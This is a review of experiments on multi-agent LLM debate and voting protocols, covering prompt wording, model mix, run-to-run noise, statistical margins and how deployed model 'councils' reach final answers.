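Every agent first assigns all the roles independently. The group then discusses the characters one by one, and after each discussion every agent writes a complete new solution. At the end, a majority vote decides each character's role, and a supervising model breaks ties. The baseline group had three agents, running GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite respectively. It went through the characters once, in a fixed order, and agents could not see each other's confidence scores. Each setting covered 100 puzzles.

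The table shows the effects Wu, Li and Li estimated with a regression on 745 results. The outcome is the share of roles the group got right, and the ranges extend about two standard errors on either side of each estimate.

| Factor | Change | Effect in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | One more agent | +6.6 | 3.9 to 9.3 |
| Depth | A second pass through the characters | +1.9 | −1.0 to 4.8 |
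| Confidence | Agents see each other's scores | +2.3 | −1.0 to 5.6 |
| Order | Fixed, instead of chosen by the agents | +3.5 | −0.2 to 7.2 |
| Difficulty | One more character | −3.0 | −4.4 to −1.6 |
| Starting accuracy | 10 points higher before the debate | +6.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 |

The published table omits the coefficients for composition, the remaining factor, although several mixed groups had positive ones. Composition also affects starting accuracy, because stronger models begin with better answers. Three copies of GPT-5-nano beat three copies of GPT-4.1-mini at every level of difficulty. Wu, Li and Li conclude that the models' strength and diversity matter most, while order and visible confidence add little.

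"Order" here means the order in which the group discusses the puzzle's characters, so the result does not conflict with the large effects of speaking order in other experiments. The evidence that order, depth and confidence add little is weaker than it seems, because all three estimates are positive and their ranges include effects of about five to seven points. Effects of that size would be large compared with the differences between voting rules.

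The 6.6-point effect of group size also can't be attributed to the extra agent alone. The fourth agent ran on the strongest model, so adding it also made the group stronger. Four agents can split two against two, which sends more decisions to the supervising model. The conclusion about diversity has a similar weakness. A mixed group of strong models did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5-nano, but the mixed group included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, which may be better at the puzzles.

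Debate itself improved on the initial vote by much more than in any experiment described so far. The share of puzzles solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters, from 6.0% to 46.7% with six and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. Logic puzzles suit debate because agents can check a proposed solution against the statements. This gives correct solutions an advantage over wrong ones, which the theorem in favour of debate requires.

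The initial vote was also a poor starting point. It solved 17.3% of the four-character puzzles, while the average agent solved 35.3% alone, presumably because two weaker agents often outvoted the strongest on at least one role. Each agent also wrote about six complete solutions per four-character puzzle during the debate, but only one for the initial vote. A vote on the same number of independent solutions would show how much of the gain came from discussion.

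### Telling agents how often to agree

One line of the prompt can matter more than any of these factors. In *Should we be going MAD?*, an early study with GPT-3.5, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) added the instruction "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to three debate methods and varied X from 0 to 100.

The effect was largest for Multi-Persona, in which one agent answers, a "devil" agent argues against it, and a judge decides. On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, the line raised its performance by about 15%. Society of Minds gained about 5%, and ChatEval hardly changed. Smit and colleagues do not say whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. Multi-Persona usually scored 57% to 58% on a larger set of questions from the same exam, so a relative gain of 15% would be nearly nine percentage points.

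Much of this gain came from fixing a bad default prompt. The original told the devil to disagree even when the first answer was right, and the debate left the final answers less accurate than the first agent's opening answers. With X set to 90, Multi-Persona went from the worst method on the medical exam to the best, ahead of voting on independent answers. But more disagreement helped on 50 arithmetic questions designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. A designer therefore needs to know how often the first answer is likely to be right before choosing X.

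Settings also generally transferred poorly between tests. Smit and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on some tests and applied them to another test of the same broad kind. With those settings, every method except Multi-Persona beat a single agent on the medical tests, but only Multi-Persona and a plain vote did so on the other tests.

### Showing agents which model they are

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) changed even less of the prompt. Their groups mixed open models such as Gemma 4, GPT-OSS, Nemotron 3 and Qwen3.6. The prompt named every agent's model family in one condition and gave only numbers such as "agent_3" in the other. The models, messages and voting procedure stayed the same.

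In the main task, agents elect a leader. Each agent casts one vote and messages two others per round, and a candidate needs at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds to win. When agents had no labels, agreement between them was almost unrelated to model family. Once they were labelled by model family, they agreed more with others of their own family, and the group split into camps. When the researchers gave agents false labels, the camps formed along those labels instead. Arbitrary colour labels also split the group, so the reputations of the model families cannot explain the split.

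With twelve agents, labels reduced the share of successful elections from 99% to 86%. On the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where the elected leader's answer becomes the group's answer, labels lowered success from 81.8% to 75.0% with nine agents and from 72.2% to 64.1% with twelve.

These losses may come more from the protocol than from worse reasoning. A group that elects no leader within 20 rounds gives no answer and fails the question, so camps can lower the score even if each agent's answer is as good as before. Taking a plurality vote on the agents' answers at the limit would avoid that part of the loss. The results for groups without labels are consistent with this. Increasing their size from nine agents to twelve cut success by 9.6 points and raised the average number of rounds from 8.4 to 12.6, probably because nine votes are harder to gather than seven.

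### Mixed models on contested policies

On questions without a correct answer, the mix of models can determine which option wins. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) simulated two policy decisions, one on child welfare and one on housing. Three agents each argued for one option, and seven evaluators then ranked the options independently. Each evaluator was assigned a priority, such as security, simplicity or practical feasibility. Every agent in the uniform groups ran on Mistral-7B, while each evaluator in the mixed groups ran on a different small model.

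Sela measured how strongly first choices concentrated on one option, from 0% for an even split to 100% for unanimity. In the child welfare scenario, concentration fell from 70.9% in uniform groups to 46.1% in mixed ones. In votes, the leading option's average support fell from about 5.6 evaluators to 4.5. The option that offered families much more help than the others still won 32 of 35 mixed runs, compared with all 25 uniform runs.

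In the housing scenario, concentration fell from 46.0% to 22.9%, and the winner often changed. Uniform groups chose public housing in 23 of 25 runs. Mixed groups chose rent control in 15 of 35 runs, public housing in 12 and deregulation in three, and tied in the other five.

Sela attributes the change to diversity, but much of it may come from giving Mistral-7B fewer votes. Mistral-7B kept one seat in the mixed groups and still chose public housing in 91% of runs. Seven copies of another model might have agreed just as strongly on a different policy. Sela also matched models to priorities by counting characteristic words in their answers, so a model that leaned towards security, for example, was likely to get a security role. Testing each of the seven models in a uniform group would show how much diversity itself contributes.

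In the same experiment, Sela reports that weighting the evaluators' votes changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs (54%), although the models, prompts and ballots stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 scored how faithfully each evaluator's reasoning followed its assigned priority, and the program multiplied the evaluator's Borda points by that score. The top two options were on average only 1.4 Borda points apart, out of a possible 14, so modest differences in weight could reverse them. Some of these changes would not repeat, because Claude's scores differed by 0.12 on average when it scored the same reasoning twice.

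Weighting also lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8% on child welfare, where several evaluators with low scores supported the favourite, but raised it from 22.9% to 26.6% on housing, where the two evaluators with the highest scores both tended to favour deregulation.

### The effects side by side

In the table, "baseline" is the score before the change. Scores are percentages for accuracy or success, except in the policy rows, which use Sela's measure of concentration. "Nine tests" refers to the tests of Zhang and colleagues.

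| What changed | Models | Task | Baseline | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 70B instead of 8B | Llama 3.1, one agent | Nine tests | 56.1 | +11.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Wording: "step by step" | GPT-4o-mini, one agent | Nine tests | 71.4 | +5.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Wording: "step by step" | GPT-4o-mini, debate | Nine tests | 74.3 | +3.8 | Zhang and colleagues |
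| Wording: how often to agree | GPT-3.5, Multi-Persona | Medical exam | No such line | About 15% | Smit and colleagues |
| Wording: family labels | Four open models, 9 agents | GPQA-Diamond | 81.8 | −6.8 | Del Giudice and colleagues |
| Wording: family labels | Four open models, 12 agents | GPQA-Diamond | 72.2 | −8.1 | Del Giudice and colleagues |
| Mix: Llama 3.1 70B added | GPT-4o-mini, debate | Nine tests | 78.2 | +1.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
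| Mix: seven models instead of one | Small open models | Child welfare | 70.9 | −24.8 | Sela |
| Mix: seven models instead of one | Small open models | Housing | 46.0 | −23.1 | Sela |
| Protocol: debate instead of one agent | GPT-4o-mini | Nine tests | 77.0 | +1.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Protocol: debate instead of a plain vote | GPT-4o-mini | Seven of the nine | 80.4 | +0.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
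| Protocol: visible confidence | GPT-5-nano and others | Logic puzzles | Hidden | +2.3, uncertain | *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* |
| Protocol: 12 agents instead of 9 | Four open models | GPQA-Diamond | 81.8 | −9.6 | Del Giudice and colleagues |
| Protocol: weighted ballots | Small open models | Housing | 22.9 | +3.7 | Sela |

The GPT-4o-mini rows are the fairest comparison because they share a model and most of their tests. In those rows, one sentence in the prompt makes several times as much difference as a debate. This ranking holds for ordinary test questions and reasonable protocols. A protocol that can end without an answer, like the leader election, can hurt performance as much as a bad prompt.

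The last row understates the effect of weighting, which changed more than half of the housing decisions. On that question, the choice of models and the method of counting could each change the winner, and the experiment did not show that one mattered more than the other.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the protocol

Zhang and colleagues' results for the two Llama models suggest that protocols matter less as models improve, though formatting failures exaggerate the trend. The best and worst of the five debate methods were 40 points apart on the average test with the 8B model and 14 points apart with the 70B model. Much of the 8B gap comes from these failures. AgentVerse, for example, scored 13.3% on MMLU with that model, when guessing would score 25%. Among the three methods that end in a majority vote, the average gap shrinks less, from 15 points to 8.

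Part of that decline comes from the tests becoming easier for the larger model. On MMLU, where the three voting methods scored between 80% and 85% with the 70B model, the gap fell from 13 points to 4. On MATH, where they scored between 44% and 59%, it rose slightly, from 14 points to 15. The methods also use different role prompts, so these gaps are not purely protocol effects. Still, they suggest that a stronger model reduces the protocol's influence mainly on questions it can already answer, and that the protocol still matters on harder ones. Comparisons of voting and consensus by model size also gave mixed results.

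Stronger models resist a wrong majority more often. In the logic puzzles, agents that started a discussion in a wrong majority ended it with the right role 34.4% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and as little as 3.6% of the time on the weaker Flash-Lite. This resistance should make a group less dependent on which answers its members see, although even the stronger model stayed wrong in about two thirds of cases. But protocol effects do not simply shrink as models get stronger, since a group of three weak agents gained almost nothing from changes in order, depth or visible confidence.

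A setting that works for one model may also not work for another. The agreement level that worked best for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4, but not for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the same period.

Del Giudice and colleagues tested the newest models in these comparisons, and those models still lost seven to eight points on GPQA-Diamond when the prompt showed family labels. However, they have only about 20 to 35 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

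Contested questions have no agreed answer, so rising accuracy cannot limit the protocol's influence on them. In the song experiment, recommendation counts swayed reasoning models less than the others but still changed their choices. Greater ability may therefore reduce imitation without removing it, and it does not separate two options that the agents rank almost equally.

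## Repeat runs and small changes of wording

Most of the accuracy differences reported so far are only a few percentage points. A group's accuracy can change by that much when the same protocol is run again, so a difference between two protocols means little until we know how much accuracy varies between repeat runs.

Suppose a group would pay a certain insurance claim in 90% of runs under protocol 1 and 60% under protocol 2. The flip rate, which is the chance that one run of each protocol gives different decisions, is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%. But even two runs of the same protocol differ 18% of the time under protocol 1 and 48% under protocol 2, an average of 33%. With two options, the flip rate exceeds this average by (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of paying under the two protocols. In this example the difference is 0.3², or 9 percentage points.

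If the protocols are equivalent, p equals q and the flip rate equals the noise floor, even if it is high. But the excess can make a real effect look small, since 9 points here correspond to a 30-point fall in the claimant's chance of being paid. Estimating p and q requires running each protocol several times on each case.

### Why identical runs differ

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw of tokens, but not all of the variation between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A commercial server processes many users' requests together, and how it groups them can change the order of addition. The error is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen,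 and the rest of the response then continues from a different word. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, followed rounding errors through a model's layers and found an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where a tiny error either grows rapidly or dies out.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often single models that evaluate answers change their verdicts across repeat runs. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's flips all came from 7 of the 29 questions, one of which had a flip rate of 50%. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier models change 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeat a question at temperature 0 or add a random string to the prompt.

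A reported temperature of 0 may also apply to only part of a run. In one debate experiment from *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), agents wrote their first answers at temperature 0.7 and revised them at 0, so repeated debates could start from different answers.

### Five agents and twelve policy questions

Agents in a group read each other's responses, so a small difference in one response can spread. An experiment in 2026 measured this with committees of five agents that discussed 12 policy questions for 20 rounds. Eleven questions had three options each. In one, the options were single-payer health care, a public option or regulated private insurers. For the twelfth, the committee had to divide resources among five ways of adapting to climate change.

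With each message, an agent stated its preferences as numbers, such as 0.5 for option A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. After the last round, every agent cast a private ballot, and a separate agent counted the ballots and announced the majority decision. (Its printed instructions do not cover a 2–2–1 split.)

The average of the five agents' preferences is the committee's position in that round. The researchers ran each committee many times and calculated D(t), the average distance between the positions of two runs at round t. If one run is at (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and another at (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), the distance is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. The largest possible distance is 1.41, between two committees that are certain of different options. A growth rate λ then summarises how fast the runs separate:

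D(t) ≈ D(0) × e^(λt)

The distance doubles every 0.693/λ rounds. On the health care question, λ was 0.0221 for copies of one model without roles, a doubling time of about 31 rounds. Giving the copies different roles raised λ to 0.0541 and cut the doubling time to about 13 rounds. Mixing different models without roles raised λ to 0.0947, which gives a doubling time of about 7 rounds. Over a 20-round discussion, the distance would grow by a factor of 1.6 for the copies without roles and 6.6 for the mixed models.

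To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers ran models on their own hardware in a deterministic setup, where exact reruns were identical. They then ran 20 versions of the scenario text that differed in wording but not in meaning. The discussions diverged and often ended in a different decision, and only the wording could have caused this.

Commercial services gave different results even for identical runs. The table shows results for a question about immigration rules, put to a committee of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini with the roles Chair, Welfare, Rights, Equity and Security. The last column shows the share of runs that did not end with the committee's most common decision. Each row covers 20 runs, except the row on wordings.

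| Committee | Growth rate | Rounds to double | Uncommon decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, temperature 0 | 0.0838 | 8 | 45% |
| Roles, temperature 0.7 | 0.0822 | 8 | 40% |
| No roles, temperature 0 | 0.0045 | 154 | 0% |
| No roles, temperature 0.7 | 0.0164 | 42 | 0% |
| Roles, but no instructions for the Chair | 0.0304 | 23 | 0% |
| Roles, but no instructions for Equity | 0.0413 | 17 | 25% |
| Roles, but no instructions for Welfare | 0.0680 | 10 | 30% |
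| Roles, but no instructions for Rights | 0.0711 | 10 | 50% |
| Roles, but no instructions for Security | 0.0822 | 8 | 45% |
| Roles, six wordings, one run each | 0.0300 | 23 | 33% |

When agents had roles and the temperature was 0, nine of the 20 identical runs departed from the most common decision. Two runs picked at random would therefore disagree at least 52% of the time. Without roles, the same model at the same temperature reached the same decision in all 20 runs. So the noise floor depends on how the committee is set up, and a figure measured on one protocol may not apply to another. Committees without roles had a majority for one option in the first round of every run, so small differences were unlikely to change the decision. The roles set agents against each other, so the vote was probably close enough that one agent changing its vote could change the decision.

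That agent was usually the Chair, which had one vote like the others and was only supposed to guide the discussion, unlike the chairs elsewhere in this reference. It changed its preferred option 2.8 times per run on average, while every other role averaged less than one change. When the researchers removed its instructions but kept the agent, all 20 runs ended with the same decision. A change from nine uncommon decisions to none is too large to put down to chance. But the committee then took a median of 16 rounds to form a majority, up from two. The other four removals do not show much, because the 95% margin on a rate of 45% over 20 runs is about 22 points.

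The six wordings in the last row split four to two between the humanitarian option and a balanced points system. The researchers take this as confirmation that wording affects the decision, but identical texts split at least as evenly on the same service, which is why the deterministic test was necessary. They also suggest that the lower growth rate shows that a new wording disturbs the discussion less than rounding errors on the server do. But this rate, λ, measures only how fast the runs separate, and different texts may start the committees further apart, leaving less room for growth.

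The effect of roles also varied by question. At temperature 0, roles raised the growth rate on six of the 12 questions and lowered it on the other six. The average growth rate rose from 0.025 to 0.037, and more than half of that increase came from the immigration question. On that question, roles raised the growth rate with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 too. The divergence also depended on how much of the earlier discussion the agents could see.

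The researchers do not claim to have proved that committees are chaotic in the mathematical sense. Chaos requires arbitrarily small differences to grow exponentially at first, and 20 rounds of noisy measurements of a distance that cannot exceed 1.41 are not enough to show that. Whether or not the committees are chaotic, anyone who ran the committee with roles once on the immigration question would have had a 45% chance of getting a decision other than its usual one.

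### Agents that change their minds without a debate

Some changes of mind in a debate would also happen if the agent simply answered again. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models judged the same set of answers, read one another's verdicts and judged again. Across 323 answers, 276 individual verdicts changed, nearly all of them towards the majority that the judge had just seen. Most of the changes also occurred when judges judged again without seeing any other verdicts, so they are weaker evidence of persuasion or conformity than they appear. Seeing the other verdicts affected the direction of the changes more than their number.

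How often a judge changed its verdict depended largely on the model, ranging from 0.7% for GLM-5-Turbo to 26.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.6. When the researchers replaced the real peer verdicts with random ones, the order of the models by this rate stayed almost the same (rank correlation 0.99).

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) studies debates among copies of one model and separates the influence of other agents from the effect of reconsidering alone. In its main setting, agents changed their answers 46.5% of the time after reading the others. When they reconsidered alone, they changed their answers 39% to 47% of the time, depending on the temperature. To isolate the influence of other agents, the study took the cases where an agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 29.2% of these, the agent changed its answer in the debate.

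Rewording the debate prompt without changing its meaning lowered that figure to 25.6% and the overall rate from 46.5% to 41.4%. This five-point drop in the overall rate is as large as many of the protocol effects in earlier sections. A researcher who compares two debate formats with one prompt each can't tell whether the better format would stay ahead if the prompts were reworded.

### How large a difference has to be

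Repeat runs on the same questions reveal only part of the uncertainty in an accuracy score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models each repeat their own answers on every run, and on 100 true-or-false questions one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning them on those questions will give the same scores, but their order could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

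If a protocol's accuracy is p on N questions, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With 375 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error of a single score is 2.6 points. When two protocols answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or 3.7 points. The 95% margin on that difference is 1.96 times its standard error, or about 7 points. Kaesberg and colleagues chose their sample sizes to give a margin of 5 points on a single score, not on a difference between protocols.

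With three separate samples of 375 questions for each protocol, the margin of error on the difference falls to about 4 points. Running the same 375 questions three times narrows the margin less, because it averages out prediction noise but not data noise. Kaesberg and colleagues ran each protocol three times on 152 MuSR questions, but MuSR has only 250, so the runs must have shared many questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same question.

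The spread of total scores across three runs is also a poor estimate of the noise. Kaesberg and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0 for ranked voting with the 8B model on MuSR, although the protocol is unlikely to be free of noise. Wang shows that measuring how answers vary on each question gives a much more accurate estimate of prediction noise.

### Using the same questions for both protocols

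A better comparison gives both protocols the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference, so only the others count. Let b be the number that only protocol 1 gets right and c the number that only protocol 2 gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/N, and when it is small, its 95% margin is about

1.96 × √((b + c) / N²)

The margin therefore depends on how often exactly one of the protocols is right. For 375 questions, it is:

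| Share of questions only one protocol gets right | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 |
| 25% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 3.2 |

Two unrelated protocols with 50% accuracy would fall in the top row, where the margin is the same as if each protocol had answered separate questions. Protocols that use the same models usually get many of the same questions right, which makes the margin smaller.

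McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If the protocols are equally accurate, each question that only one gets right is equally likely to favour either. Suppose that, out of 375 questions, only protocol 1 is right on 25 and only protocol 2 is right on 10, a difference of 4 percentage points. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only 1.7% of the time, so the difference is probably real. If the split were 45 to 30, the difference would still be 4 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

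Researchers need the result for every question to run this test, but papers often publish only totals. Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of different models, is that the standard error of a paired difference on most benchmarks is about √(p(1 − p)/N), the same as for one score. This gives a margin of about 5 points for 50% accuracy (p) and 375 questions (N). The margin could be smaller when two protocols use the same model.

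Here is the rule applied to three gaps between majority consensus and simple voting in Kaesberg and colleagues' results. Both margins assume one run per question, and all figures are in points.

| Model and test | Questions | Gap | Margin, separate questions | Margin, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 374 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, SQuAD 2.0 | 373 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
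| Llama 3 70B, MuSR | 152 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 7.8 |

The SQuAD gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, although answer extraction could still explain it. SQuAD scores allow partial credit, so the true margins of error are somewhat smaller than those shown. The MuSR gap is well within the margin. The MMLU-Pro gap is borderline, and averaging over three runs might make it significant. But the study's seven protocols make 21 pairs on each test, so about one pair per test would pass a 95% threshold by chance even if all seven were equally good.

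Applying different voting rules to the same ballots can detect even smaller differences, because the agents answer only once and rerunning them adds no noise to the comparison. In the voting-rule experiment by Zhao, Wang and Peng, Borda led plurality by two points with GPT-3.5 on 1,283 MMLU-Pro questions. If exactly one of the two rules was right on 6% of those questions, the margin of error on that lead would be 1.3 points. A two-point gap between voting rules can therefore be better supported than a four-point gap between two kinds of discussion.

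For protocols that need new answers, running each question several times makes much smaller differences detectable. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models with about 50% accuracy. If two models answer separate questions, their scores must differ by 11 points to pass the 95% threshold. Using the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is typically larger than data noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. The formulas for paired comparisons of language models go back to Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which also advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

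### A pipeline compared with itself

Noise between repeat runs can easily be mistaken for an effect, as an experiment in *CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows. In its system for diagnosing rare diseases, one agent ranks the possible diagnoses, and others then check the result, propose follow-up questions and write an explanation. The researchers removed these later agents one at a time and reran the system on all 624 patients. The later agents cannot affect the ranking, so accuracy changed only because the system is not deterministic.

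Instead, accuracy changed by up to 2.4 points, because each rerun asked the ranking agent again at temperature 0.3. The largest change was an increase when the researchers removed the agent that writes the explanation, even though that agent runs after the diagnosis is made. Even this change was not significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.063). In another comparison, the top diagnosis switched between right and wrong for 57 patients (9.1%), which gives a margin of 2.4 points by the formula above.

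Other systems are steadier. *MemCode* (2026) ran a memory system based on GPT-4o-mini six times at temperature 0 on 1,540 questions about long conversations. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. A range of about that size would be expected if roughly 3% of answers changed between right and wrong from one run to the next. The system does not use debate, and the large number of questions also helps keep the total stable.

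Published error bars may understate the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If they are 50% too small, a reported margin of 3 points should be 6, which is larger than most of the gaps between voting and consensus.

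## What the designer controls and how to check it

Whoever chooses the protocol also determines some of the group's decisions. In the nine-agent example, the same ballots elect A, B or C depending on the voting rule. The designer's power depends largely on when they choose. If they choose before any case arrives, the protocol may favour one kind of verdict, but they can't use it to single out a particular claimant. They can do so if, in each case, they see what every protocol would decide before choosing one.

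### Choosing before or after the results

Suppose two protocols decide ten insurance claims. Both approve claims 1 and 2 and reject claims 3 and 4. Protocol 1 approves claims 5 to 7 and rejects 8 to 10, while protocol 2 does the reverse. An insurer that commits to either protocol pays five claims, but one that runs both and picks the result it prefers for each claim can pay as few as two or as many as eight, and can still cite a reasonable protocol for every decision.

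A designer can also get a preferred outcome by rerunning a single protocol. If a group refuses a certain claim in 10% of runs, five runs will include at least one refusal 41% of the time. Committing to one protocol therefore does little to prevent this unless the commitment also fixes the number of runs.

A designer can overstate a protocol's accuracy without meaning to. Suppose a designer tests seven protocols that are all 50% accurate, each on its own sample of 375 questions. The best score will be about 3.5 points too high on average, because the designer picked the luckiest of seven. Testing the winner on fresh questions removes this error. *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared several ways of combining answers from agents with expert roles. A written synthesis did best on business questions, but relying on one agent did better in law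 (75% against 50%) and software engineering (80% against 50%). Liu suggests choosing the method by domain. That may be right, but with several methods compared across six domains, a method could easily come out best in a domain by chance, so the advice needs testing on new questions.

A designer who runs only one protocol can still choose its rules after the fact, for example by seeing who would win a tied vote before deciding that ties need another round. Error Statistics' *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) quotes the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken on the same problem in data analysis, where a single analysis can mislead if the analyst would have made different choices with different data.

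### Agenda control

Political scientists use the term agenda control for the power to decide which options come to a vote and in what order. In the earlier three-agent cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If a committee chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so the chair can choose the winner by setting the order. Starting with A against B elects C, because A wins the first vote and then loses to C. Starting with B against C elects A, and starting with A against C elects B.

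In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a much stronger result for policies that vary along two or more dimensions, such as spending on several programmes. Unless some policy can survive a majority vote against every alternative, which is rare in this setting, a chair can lead the group from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes. The theorem assumes that the chair knows everyone's preferences and controls every proposal, and that voters compare each pair of policies without considering later votes. Foresight changes the outcome in the three-agent example. Agents that know A would lose to C treat the first vote, A against B, as a choice between C and B, so B wins instead of C. The order still matters, but the chair needs a different one to elect C.

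Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that election results therefore reflect the voting rule and the agenda as well as what voters want. Critics such as Gerry Mackie replied that such cycles are rare in real votes.

Most of the protocol effects in earlier sections don't need a cycle. In the nine-agent example, B beats both rivals, so it wins a series of pairwise votes in any order, yet plurality elects A. McKelvey's setting also fits few of the experiments so far. The closest is the committee question about dividing resources among five ways of adapting to climate change. But a designer can run the group privately under every order and throw away the unwanted results, while a human chair has to predict how members will vote.

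### What deployed councils publish

People who use a group of models as a product can judge its protocol only if the maker describes it. The most fully documented example is llm-council, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted on GitHub in November 2025 (Language Log, *LLM Council*, 2025). *LLM Council* by akillness reproduces the program's code and default settings.

By default, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 answer the user's question independently. Each model ranks all four answers, including its own, which are labelled Response A to Response D. Gemini 3 Pro, as "Chairman", then reads the answers and rankings and writes the final answer.

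The code contains several details that this outline leaves out:

- The labels follow the order of the models in the settings file. If all four models respond, GPT-5.1 is always Response A, so any preference for the first answer always benefits the same model.
- The program hides authors from the rankers but not from the chair, which also wrote one of the answers. The chair's prompt shows every answer under its model's name. Del Giudice and colleagues found that such names can change how models treat each other.
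- The program calculates each answer's average rank, which amounts to a Borda count, but doesn't give the averages to the chair. It doesn't tell the chair which label belongs to which model either, so the chair has to work this out from the order and content of the answers.
- If a ranking lacks the required heading, the program takes the answers in the order in which the text mentions them. An answer that the critique discusses first can then count as ranked first.

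So the rankings are only advice to the chair, which can overrule four identical ones. If the chair fails to respond, the user gets an error message, even though the program already has the rankings it needs to name a winner. The interface displays the individual answers and rankings, so a user can find a dissenting answer that the chair left out. A later package, *Multi-model LLM deliberation with anonymized peer review*, shuffles the answers before ranking and gives the chair the combined rankings.

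Microsoft offers two protocols, Critique and Council, in Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes both. In Critique, one model researches and drafts a report, and a second reviews it and writes an improved final version, although the post describes this as review without a second author. In Council, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a full report, and a third model, the judge, summarises where they agree and differ. Microsoft's help page confirms that users keep both reports.

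Perplexity's Model Council sends a question to three models. According to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*, a separate model then resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that points out remaining disagreements. OpenRouter's Fusion sends a prompt to a panel of models, and a judge compares their answers. BuildrLab's *OpenRouter Fusion turns multi-model deliberation into an API feature* reports that the panel can have up to eight members.

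| System | Who drafts | Who reviews | Who writes the final answer | What happens to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm-council | Four models | The same four, by ranking | One of the four | Stays visible in the separate answers |
| Researcher, Critique | One model | A second model | The second model | No separate place for it |
| Researcher, Council | Two models | A judge | Nobody; the judge writes a summary | Both reports remain |
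| Perplexity Model Council | Three models | A separate model | The same separate model | The answer points it out |
| OpenRouter Fusion | Up to eight models | A judge | A model that works from the judge's analysis | The judge lists contradictions |
| Liu's Meta Council | Agents with expert roles | A synthesis model | The synthesis model | Has its own section |

None of these systems decides the final answer by vote. In the survey of 52 systems, too, one agent or a small leading group made the decisions more often than a vote did. The choice of the model that decides is therefore probably the most important setting in many of these products, and users can't always see or change it. OpenRouter lets users replace both the panel and the judge, and lists which models ran. Microsoft's post does not specify which model drafts and which reviews in Critique, whether the judge in Council is told which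 model wrote each report, or which report it is given first. Earlier experiments found that this kind of ordering can reverse a judge's verdict.

The protocol can also differ from one request to the next. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a version of Fusion for its open-source routing software in which each type of request has its own panel, judge, prompt templates and rule for handling errors. A research question might go to models from three companies, and a private question only to models on the operator's own computers. A full disclosure would therefore have to include how the router classifies requests.

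### Ideas that a council leaves out

When a chair writes the final answer, the protocol also affects which ideas reach the reader. *LLM councils show groupthink* (Krishnan, 2026) tested this with eight strategy problems and eight writing tasks. Three models answered each prompt. Then a fourth model blended the answers, a selector picked one complete answer, or the models reviewed each other and a chair wrote a summary, as in llm-council.

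Krishnan used Claude Sonnet to break the answers into separate ideas and grouped those with the same meaning. Two judges rated the ideas without knowing which model had produced them or whether a council had kept them. Of the highly rated ideas that only one model had proposed, blending kept 22%, peer review 24% and picking one answer about 37%. One of the lost ideas was a data-recovery plan that asked users to confirm doubtful details, such as a shipping address, at their next login.

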